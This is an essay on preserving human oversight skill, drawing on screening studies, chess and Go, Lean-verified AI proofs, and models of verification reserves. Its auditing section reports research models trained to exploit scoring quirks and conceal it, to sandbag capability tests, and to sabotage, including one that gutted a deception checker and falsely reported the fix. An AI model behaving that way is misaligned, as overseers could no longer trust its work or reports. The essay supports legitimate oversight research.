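In some jobs, a second inspector may be a better use of money than planted errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into simulated breast screening did not improve detection compared with having two people check the images. But Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree on whether a second inspector reduces the low-prevalence effect.

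### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports in many countries use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag during everyday screening. The system tells the screener immediately if she has caught a fictional threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports, following EU rules, use the share of these threats a screener catches to decide who may keep screening. Screeners below the minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return.

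The planted threats make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. They could also help with vigilance, because a supervisor who sees a screener's hit rate drop during a shift can give her a break. It is harder to establish whether they help screeners catch more real weapons. Becker and colleagues present this as a possibility supported by their laboratory results, and Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how realistic the images were, not how well screeners detected real threats.

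At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the fictional threats. The score counts only hits, so a screener could raise it by flagging more bags overall, which would send more harmless ones to a second search. It may also be a poor guide to performance on real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report in which baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of targets. The two figures come from different tests and shouldn't be compared directly, but a gap that large is a reason for caution about the 88%.

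Some planted threats also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted threats. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake image, which would raise their scores without improving security.

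### Mammograms with known answers

Breast-screening test sets avoid the problem of fake targets by using images of real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Britain's PERFORMS scheme, which dates from 1991, is compulsory for everyone who reads screening mammograms. Readers get 60 cases twice a year, including some difficult cancers. Ordinary work is too slow a test. *Look how far we have come* reports that there are only 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened, so an audit can take several years to collect enough data on one reader.

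Test scores are related to performance on real patients. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen and James, 2020) found that readers with unusually low PERFORMS scores detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for other readers.

However, the relationship is too weak to rank individuals. An abstract in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018* compared 533 readers on the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer, both in the test and in practice. It reports a "strong, positive correlation", but the coefficient (Kendall's tau) was only 0.141. This means that for two readers picked at random, the one with the better test score also does better in practice about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

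An Australian study shows how a test can reward a change in criterion. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 readers for two years before and two years after their first test set. The 28 whose real detection rate rose performed differently on the test from the 13 whose rate fell.

| Median result on the test | Detection rate later rose | Detection rate later fell |
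|---|---|---|
| Hits | 92.5% | 85% |
| False alarms | 33.5% | 17% |
| d′, calculated from the medians | 1.87 | 1.99 |

Readers who improved at work had caught more cancers on the test mainly because they had flagged more women. Their d′ was no higher, and Qenam and colleagues also found no significant difference on a similar measure. The changes at work may also be partly due to chance, because readers who improved had started with a low detection rate and those who declined had started with a high one.

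The choice of practice cases may shift people's criterion in the other direction too. In October 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set built around features that look suspicious but don't need further investigation. *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* reports that the 317 readers who took the tests before and after this set recalled significantly fewer women afterwards. There was no comparison group, so it isn't certain that the set caused the drop. But overseers of AI would probably benefit from seeing harmless oddities as well as real errors, especially if their practice material contains an unrealistic number of faults.

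### AI models with hidden flaws

In an *auditing game*, one group trains an AI model to have a flaw, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known example at Anthropic in 2025 with four human teams. The researchers taught a language model about dozens of supposed quirks in the scoring programs often used to rate such models' answers during training, such as giving higher scores to film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained the model to exploit these quirks and conceal that it was doing so.

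Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model for other researchers in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They argue that it is realistic because AI models are known to exploit flaws in how they are scored. An auditor has to see that many harmless-looking habits share one cause, as three of the four teams did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute made the task harder. Its red team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, a behaviour known as *sandbagging*. The others were decoys, and any of them could have distracting habits such as switching languages. A single blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. Jordan and Joseph report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the team classified only one of the five correctly.

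The blue team's success depended on its access to the models. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that reading the models' answers and questioning the models achieved very little. Measuring their internal activity was more promising until the red team used the distracting habits to cause false alarms. In a later phase, the blue team could retrain the models. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it also improved honest models, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

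Auditors did much better when the models made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two that were not saboteurs (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). In one test, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that checked other models for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

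Bowman, who does similar audits of Anthropic's real models, didn't know which models were which. He had two hours and the results of about 2,100 test conversations that an AI agent had run. He classified all five models correctly, whereas the agent's summary and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had marked the incriminating conversations as suspicious, but they were hard to notice among so many. Bowman found them, and so improved on the summary, by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

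### What the games leave out

People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic has therefore also given the games to AI agents. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that agents solved Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time, or 42% when they pooled the findings of many attempts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each built with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent found the flaw in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so a current model would probably do better.

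These percentages measure only hits. Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, and an attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. Nine wrong guesses did not lower the score, but in a real audit they could send engineers looking for nine problems that don't exist.

Flaws are also much more common in the games than in ordinary work. Three of Bowman's five models were saboteurs. An auditor who expects to find something may keep reading after an hour without results, but one who has just cleared 40 sound models in a row may stop sooner. Adding many more sound models would better test whether auditors persist when flaws are rare, but it would also make the games much slower.

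None of these games included a measure of whether playing made people better auditors. AuditBench could supply material for such a study, but a trainee could use each of its 14 flaws only once. A researcher would need to train people on some flaws and test them on others, with sound models included, to see whether they get better at telling flawed models from sound ones (a higher d′) or just learn to recognise the flaws they trained on.

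### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Becker and colleagues' results suggest that practice helps mainly when planted faults look like real ones. AI models with planted flaws may differ from naturally flawed models in ways that auditors come to rely on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues examined 33 models that had been given narrow extra training and found that it left easily recognisable marks on the models' internal activity. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave no such mark. An AI auditor who searches for these marks could be doing the same thing as an inspector who spots a badly pasted gun.

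How a flaw is planted also affects how hard it is to find. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate across tools was 51% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing their flaw. It was 22% on the hardest, which had the same flaws but had learned from examples of the flawed behaviour and then had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind is closer to a natural flaw. Natural flaws could even be easier to find than planted ones. The AI Security Institute notes that a model that was truly sandbagging would probably have to reason about when to do it, which might expose the sandbagging.

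Researchers are trying to make the exercises more lifelike. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes tests of whether a flawed model's reasoning and internal activity look natural. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor real instructions, tools and code to use in building its test conversations. The conversations then passed for real ones 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%.

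### Real incidents as practice cases

Accounts of AI incidents published in 2026 could supply practice cases that are realistic from the start, much as past patients do for PERFORMS. But a published account usually explains what went wrong, which an overseer has to work out for herself. She would need to see the original request, the AI system's actions and its final report, and to read the explanation only after deciding whether anything had gone wrong. She would also need records of similar sessions in which nothing went wrong, so that her false alarms could be counted.

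Developers may be reluctant to release such records if they contain customers' data or reveal security weaknesses. Well-known incidents also make poor tests, because trainees may have read about them. Instructors could put the same mistake into a different project, though the case would then be partly artificial again. No real or planted cases exist for faults that nobody has yet imagined.

Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only the mistakes somebody noticed. Breast screening partly corrects for this because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms later, and doctors can then go back to the earlier image. A mistake in an AI-written report may never be found. Organisations could look for such mistakes by rechecking a random sample of approved work, with more time and better tools than the first reviewer had. Any errors they found would make especially good practice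 cases, because a real overseer had already missed them.

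## Chess, Go and mathematics: human experts and stronger machines

A second review of approved work finds only the errors that the second reviewer can recognise. If an AI system is much better than people at a task, some of its mistakes may be impossible for any human expert to recognise, whatever their training. Even a simulator that trained people as well as real work does would only produce the kind of experts that professions already have. Machines have been stronger than human players at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since the mid-2010s, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

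### Training against a machine

Chess computers became popular in the late 1970s, about two decades before one beat a reigning world champion. Western players could buy them, but Soviet players couldn't because of a microchip shortage, according to the podcast *Mastering the Game* (2023). *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023), the study discussed in the podcast, used this difference to analyse more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Players with access to a computer improved, apparently because it stood in for scarce human training partners.

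Unlike most trials of AI patients, this study measured performance in real competition. But it measured access to computers rather than hours spent with them, so it can't supply a value for σ. Other differences in how the West and the Soviet Union changed over those years could also have contributed to the result.

The computers were an imperfect substitute. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players who trained with them did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them. The two researchers recommend combining AI training with real-world practice and human partners, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI can improve human performance*. An overseer of AI has less need to recognise human mistakes, since she will mostly face a machine's, but she has to see the machine's mistakes to learn from them. Players could beat early chess computers, but a far stronger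 machine makes few errors that she could notice.

Go provides evidence on machines that are stronger than human experts. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They found that professionals began making significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. Professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

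Professional Go players were already among the most thoroughly trained experts in any field, yet they had evidently overlooked good moves for decades. A simulator built from their old games would have taught students to overlook the same moves.

The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Its measure of quality also came from a program, so a player who memorised the openings that program rated highest would score well even if she couldn't explain them. Her score would fall if she correctly rejected a move that the program wrongly rated best. The results are good evidence that people can learn from a stronger machine, but little evidence about whether they can correct one.

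### When the human stops helping the machine

In the "freestyle" chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008, people could play with computer help. These human-machine teams, called *centaurs*, did better than the best humans or the best machines alone, according to *Modeling the Centaur*. People often cited this result to argue that humans would remain useful alongside AI.

However, ordinary chess skill may not determine success even in a centaur. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments and concluded that AI made people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete.

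In correspondence chess, players have days to think and can consult engines. In the 32nd world championship, 119 of 136 games were draws, according to *Random Posts* (2025), a chess blog, and human errors decided a few of the others. The champion, Jon Edwards, said better hardware was one of the things that made a difference. The blogger also describes using an engine to draw two games against a much higher-ranked International Master.

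The human may still add something despite so many draws, because if two nearly perfect players usually draw, even a real improvement in one side's moves will rarely change the result. People also still choose the engine and hardware, and decide which positions to search for longer. But getting the most out of an engine is a different skill from finding a better move than the engine would.

Even a skilled overseer can do harm by overruling a strong machine. Suppose an engine picks a bad move in one of every 1,000 positions, and its overseer notices half of the bad moves and wrongly objects to 1% of the good ones. Her d′ is 2.33, slightly higher than inspector A's or C's in the earlier example. Yet for every bad move she corrects, she rejects about 20 good ones. She would be more useful if her objection triggered another check, such as a longer search by a different engine, instead of changing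 the move.

### What a proof checker settles

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people think it has solved chess and Go. A very important difference for oversight is that a chess engine usually can't prove that its move is best, whereas an AI that solves a mathematical problem can supply a proof that a much simpler program can check.

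Mathematicians badly needed such a program in autumn 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had made with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

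Alpöge released it instead as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every definition, statement and proof step in Lean is precise enough for a computer to check. A small program called the *kernel* tests each step against the rules of logic, which doesn't require understanding what the proof is about.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such languages themselves. Translating a proof about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 years of human work and produced 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

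In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published shortly before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers answered all four within a day of Alpöge's release.

| Question | How the volunteers answered it |
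|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | They used the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
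| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independent checkers accepted it |

Only the first question requires much knowledge of number theory. The others mostly need computing power and people who know Lean well. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory. To finish, he had to rely on Anthropic, the company whose work he was checking, for temporary access to a much larger one.

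The last question became more urgent in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In theory, a model could use a bug to "prove" something false. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he had not seen a model try this unless asked. He nevertheless built one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and his checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

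Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but none that had one.

### Does the statement say what people meant?

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Under the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean statement is false because it uses natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this quickly.

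That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless Lean has a bug. A statement that is accidentally easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition includes an impossible condition, any theorem about all the objects that meet the definition is automatically true. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who understood the definition would realise that the theorem applied to nothing.

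Some theorem statements are too long to check quickly. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is the existence of the proof.

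Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. In a post on Xena, Buzzard counts about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code where the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. In one case, a paper claimed to settle a question open since 1960, but the code proved only a weaker corollary. The mathematician Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean-verified results, partly because people without Lean expertise struggle to tell what a piece of code proves.

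The written argument can also differ from the checked one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found, in a paper summarised by Torres, that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. A student who carefully studies the written proof may therefore be learning an argument that Lean never checked.

### From a correct proof to an understood one

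Mathematicians want a proof to give them ideas they can use elsewhere, as well as to show that a theorem is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. People could read the first two, though the second still needed work before it became a properly written proof. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

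Experts do much of the work of making AI results understandable. Before releasing an earlier result on fluid equations, Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form. Buckmaster then explained some of the main ideas by phone to Tao (2026), who called this "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Experts can also improve on what a machine finds. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and human mathematicians substantially strengthened the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

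An AI solution could sometimes leave experts with less to do and less to learn. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem "as a source of further advances". He argued that the answer would make little difference to weather forecasting or other practical uses. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it. Research mathematicians learn from open problems much as junior engineers learn from small bugs, so AI can remove valuable practice for leading experts as well as for beginners.

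### Can AI help people judge work beyond their ability?

The argument that oversight requires less expertise is strongest where AI can point to a specific mistake. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI by one mathematician and already studied for months by another. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, readers had written to Vakil about problems that various AI models had helped them find. Confirming a flaw in a proof that long can be much easier than finding it, because the reader may need to understand only a few steps.

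AI can also put a proof into a form that a machine can check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify her own papers in Lean. Catalini and colleagues assume that the cost of checking work rises proportionally as the reviewer's expertise falls. That assumption doesn't hold for a proof written in Lean, because the kernel gives the same result whoever runs it, but the reviewer's expertise still matters for checking the statement being proved.

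Dana Moshkovitz's experience supports the other side. She is a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, and she told Aaronson that OpenAI's paper was so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. She asked the model Astra what one central component of the proof was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. AI helped her, but she already knew that the proof needed such a guarantee and what a reasonable one would look like. She also noticed that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. A beginner using the same model might have accepted a fluent summary of the proof.

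These cases have no comparison groups, and nobody counted the failures. The people who reported problems in the 940-page proof may have been experts, and we don't know how often the same models would object to a sound proof. The audit of planted saboteurs at Anthropic was a better test because the organisers knew the right answers. Bowman identified every saboteur from conversations that an AI agent had run, but he audits models for a living, so the result shows only that AI can help an expert do more. To show whether AI can replace that expertise, a trial would need to give novices the same conversations.

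The value of an AI's help depends largely on whether it gives the person something she can check. If a model flags a particular step, she can examine that step, but if it flags nothing, she has to trust the model, which is riskier if she learned from a similar one and shares its blind spots. A Lean proof is valuable because it lets her check even a favourable verdict. Most work has no equivalent. No proof checker can confirm that a treatment plan suits a patient or that a contract protects a client, and people may disagree about what either would mean.

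Where a checker exists, instructors could also use it to train people. They could give students a mix of correct and subtly wrong definitions and ask them to find the wrong ones, then prove each one wrong by deriving something absurd from it, such as a counterexample to a known theorem. Lean would check each derivation immediately, without a teacher. But students who found no absurdity would still need someone to tell them whether the definition meant what its author intended.

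## Keeping a reserve of human overseers

A proof checker gives the same result however little mathematics its user remembers. Most automated checkers are less dependable. For example, a service that scans software changes for errors can go offline, or the software can change until the scanner no longer covers part of it. The organisation still has to maintain the software, and may simply plan for experienced staff to review the changes by hand. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this *handover*. It works only if the staff can still find the errors.

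In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model how much human skill an organisation in this position would choose to keep. One of them is the economist who distinguished execution from evaluation, and the other works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their model, a better checker can leave the organisation with less human skill to fall back on.

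### Why a better checker makes human skill less valuable

In Gan and Gan's model, three kinds of evidence help people find an error: what anyone can see, such as whether the program crashes, what trained reviewers add, and what the checker adds. Gan and Gan measure this evidence in units of d′ squared because independent pieces of evidence add up in those units. Here d′ measures how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones. In the model, the evidence available to anyone is worth 0.25, and reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound changes.

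If training gives the reviewers skill worth 2.46 units, the model's formula shows how much that skill helps alongside different checkers.

| Checker's contribution | Errors detected without trained skill | Errors detected with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 50% | 37 points |
| Weak (2.25) | 47% | 72% | 25 points |
| Medium (6.25) | 82% | 91% | 9 points |
| Strong (16) | 99.1% | 99.6% | 0.5 points |

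The reviewers' skill is the same in every row and costs the same to maintain. The strong checker leaves hardly any errors for them to find, so their skill adds almost nothing until the checker fails. An organisation with such a checker therefore has less reason to pay for that skill.

### From 99.3% to 21.5%

Gan and Gan then work out what three organisations would do, each with a different checker. Each organisation loses 15% of its reviewers' skill per period and can rebuild it by reserving routine work for people or by paying for training. It chooses the mix that minimises the cost of maintaining skill plus the harm from missed errors. The checkers are down 20% of the time. Their failures are infrequent but last about eight periods on average. The table shows what happens when a checker fails after working for a long time.

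| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill kept | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker catches nearly every error until the checker fails, and then misses almost four in five. People with no specialist training would do only slightly worse. The organisation starts rebuilding at once and closes most of the gap within ten periods, but by then the errors it missed early on are already in the software.

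All of these figures are model outputs, and Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration. The model also assumes that:

- managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of missed errors;
- everyone knows as soon as the checker fails;
- errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and nobody times them to coincide with a failure;
- people's evidence is independent of the checker's, and they make full use of both;
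- new practice or training adds skill from the next period.

Several of these assumptions are generous. An update that disables the checker may also introduce unusual errors, and people often defer to a tool they are used to. On the other hand, some tools may be most useful to an expert who can interpret their output, in which case a better checker could make expertise more valuable and the main result might not hold.

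For simulation, the most important assumption is the price of training. Training initially costs 0.15 per unit of skill, compared with 1 for reserving routine work, but it gets more expensive as the organisation buys more. That is why the organisation with the strong checker drops routine practice entirely but keeps a little training. Catalini and colleagues assume how much an hour of simulation teaches, and Gan and Gan assume what the resulting skill costs, but neither number comes from data on people who check AI output.

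The organisation with the strong checker isn't necessarily making a mistake. Over the long run, including periods when the checker fails, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. If a single missed error could be catastrophic, managers may care more about the miss rate during failures. They could then set a minimum skill level, such as always keeping enough skill to detect half of the errors without the checker.

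This floor adds nothing to total costs with the weak or medium checker and about 15% with the strong one. Even so, total costs per period, including the harm from missed errors, are 0.81 with the strong checker and the floor, compared with 1.20 with the medium checker. Leaving aside the price of the checkers, the organisation should get the better checker and spend part of the saving on people. With a floor, managers also don't need to estimate how often the checker will fail, which is hard for rare events.

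### Why a promise to retrain isn't enough

An organisation could plan to retrain its staff after the checker fails, but retraining takes time. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period and gets no benefit from new training until the fifth period. If it starts at 1, three losses of 10% leave it with 0.729 in the fourth period. To still have 1 by then, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

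People already in training reduce the requirement. If a group due to qualify in the third period will add 0.2, the organisation can start with about 1.125.

The same calculation applies to a detection target. If reviewers must still find half of the errors in the fourth period, they need to find about 60% when the checker first fails, assuming they wrongly flag 5% of sound changes throughout.

The reserve an organisation needs grows quickly with the time it takes to train someone. If each period is a month, a 10% loss per period is close to the rate implied by the half-life for accuracy in Tatel and Ackerman's review. The organisation would then have to start with 3.2 times the skill it needs if training takes one year, and 11 times if it takes two, which is unrealistic. These figures are probably too high, because experienced people may lose skill more slowly and reviewers who check by hand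 during the failure get some practice. Even so, an organisation can't wait for a failure before it starts training people in a profession that takes years to learn.

### Measuring the reserve

Gan and Gan would estimate most of the quantities from tests in which people look for known errors among sound cases.

| Quantity | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Skill required | Choose a detection target and an acceptable false-alarm rate, convert them to d′ squared, and subtract the evidence that needs no trained skill |
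| Evidence available to anyone | Test people without the specialist training |
| Skill available | Test trained people without the checker and subtract the untrained score |
| Checker's contribution | Test the same people with and without it, and score the checker alone |
| Skill lost per period | Repeat the tests and compare the scores with records of practice and training |
| Delay before training helps | Look up how long trainees take to become competent |
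| Skill already on its way | Count the trainees due to qualify |

For example, to detect 90% of errors with 5% false alarms, reviewers would need a skill level of 8.31, which is 3.4 times the level that the organisation with the medium checker keeps.

Testing people and the checker separately also helps to find problems. If people do worse with the checker than the two separate scores predict, they may be ignoring some of its evidence, deferring to it too much or making the same mistakes as the checker. A fall in the checker's own score on new cases can reveal an unnoticed failure.

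The test cases should resemble what reviewers would face in a real failure. If the checker fails because the software has changed, reviewers will have to judge unfamiliar code, and a test on familiar code will overestimate how well they can do that.

Measuring how fast skill fades is much harder. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ squared with a standard error of about 0.8, but in the organisation with the medium checker, d′ squared would fall by only 0.37 in a period without practice or training. By a rough calculation, about 40 reviewers would each have to take the test twice before their average loss was twice its standard error. Small organisations would have to pool their results or wait longer between tests.

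### A staggered trial

Nobody has yet shown that a better checker causes people to lose skill in the way the model predicts. The Polish colonoscopy study comes closest, but something other than AI could have caused the fall in detection.

Gan and Gan propose a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which teams receive a checking tool in a random order until all of them have it. The researchers would test everyone beforehand, record how much practice and training each team did, and test people without the tool at intervals. They could then compare teams that had used the tool for different lengths of time with teams still waiting for it over the same period, so a busy winter would affect all of them.

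They also suggest giving extra training to randomly chosen teams, to see whether it prevents a decline. It would be worth dividing those teams again, so that some practise on simulated cases and others on real work reserved for them. That would give an estimate of σ for checking AI output, which none of the trials in medicine, aviation or the military provides.

The main weakness is that the comparison ends when the last team gets the tool, so a six-month rollout can't reveal a loss of skill that takes three years to develop. The organisation could leave a few teams without the tool for longer, but it would lose the tool's benefits in those teams. If skill held up over a long trial despite much less practice, keeping a reserve might require giving up very little.

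### Simulation or reserved work?

Gan and Gan allow simulation to replace routine practice, but the 2011 review they cite, by McGaghie and colleagues, is weak support for doing so. They do accept that organisations would have to test, for each task, whether exercises cover the range of cases people meet in routine work.

Reserving some real work for people avoids this problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They based this and their other proposals on earlier research and did not test whether the proposals keep overseers competent.

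In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that an AI system that distributes tasks should occasionally give people work it would otherwise have given to AI, purely to maintain their skills. The system would track what each junior can do and choose tasks slightly beyond that. It could also supply a template or do part of the task, then withdraw this help as the junior improved. For example, a new engineer might get a small bug with the faulty file already marked, and a month later get a similar bug without the hint.

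This could restore much of the practice that Yu and Moon fear juniors are losing, but it wouldn't guarantee useful feedback. To provide it, an AI system could do the same task separately and reveal its answer only after the person had finished. An experienced colleague should settle any disagreements, since the junior might otherwise learn the AI's mistakes along with its strengths.

### Minimums, rotation and pauses

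Practice minimums can make sure that people do the reserved work. Gan and Gan suggest taking three elements from the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the checker, and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on the detection target instead of on hours. This is sensible because people can meet a quota and still lose some of their skill, as the comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots suggests.

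Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish doctors in effect did this from day to day, so if AI caused their decline, frequent rotation didn't prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better. An organisation could also keep a permanent team that never uses the checker, but its whole reserve would be a few people who might resign.

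Planted errors could help an organisation decide who needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose that when an overseer misses one, this could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They acknowledge that closely monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

Some organisations may need little or no reserve because they can stop work when the checker fails. A company can usually delay a new feature for a week, but a hospital can't close its emergency department, and postponing an urgent security patch may be riskier than releasing it unchecked. Pausing also works only if somebody notices the failure. A second checker could keep the work going if the same problem doesn't disable both.

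A less drastic option is to flag more cases. If the organisation with the strong checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, it initially detects 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. Someone then has to recheck or hold back one sound change in five, which may be acceptable for a few days but not for months.

### Who pays for unused skill?

In the main example, organisations bear all the harm from the errors they miss. In practice, customers, patients or the public often bear some of it, which weakens the incentive to maintain skill. Gan and Gan calculate that if an organisation with the medium checker bore only 30% of the harm, it would maintain skill at 0.57 instead of 2.46. The organisation would then detect 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first failed. If it bore less than about 3.4% of the harm, it would never invest in skill at all.

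Making organisations liable for more of the harm would help, but even an organisation that bears all of it may accept poor detection during rare failures.

Competition also discourages firms from reserving work for people. A firm that reserves a tenth of its work pays for this every month, while the benefit may not appear for years. A rival that doesn't can charge less, and its results may look just as good until its checker fails. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar incentive for AI agents to skip expensive safety checks, and they want checks to be mandatory for certain types of task. Firms that train juniors also risk losing them to competitors that spent nothing on training.

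Firms that keep their skills may gain some advantage from it. Gan and Gan cite a model by Bauer (2026) in which preserved skill, combined with liability, can signal competence to clients who can't judge the work themselves. An auditing firm might attract clients by publishing how many errors its staff find without AI. But clients would need a way to verify the figure, and the firm would be tempted to choose an easy test.

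Regulators could reduce the disadvantage by requiring every competitor to keep the same minimum reserve. Firms could also share the cost of practice cases, much as nuclear operators share operating experience. Sharing the overseers would be riskier, because if many firms used the same checker and it failed, they would all need the same people at once.

Even a well-funded reserve can fail if managers reward speed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of changes she approves has little reason to check any of them by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets, rewarding good oversight, and not assigning reviews to people who benefit when the AI's output is approved.

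### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* AI systems, which can include systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Developers must also enable overseers to understand a system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

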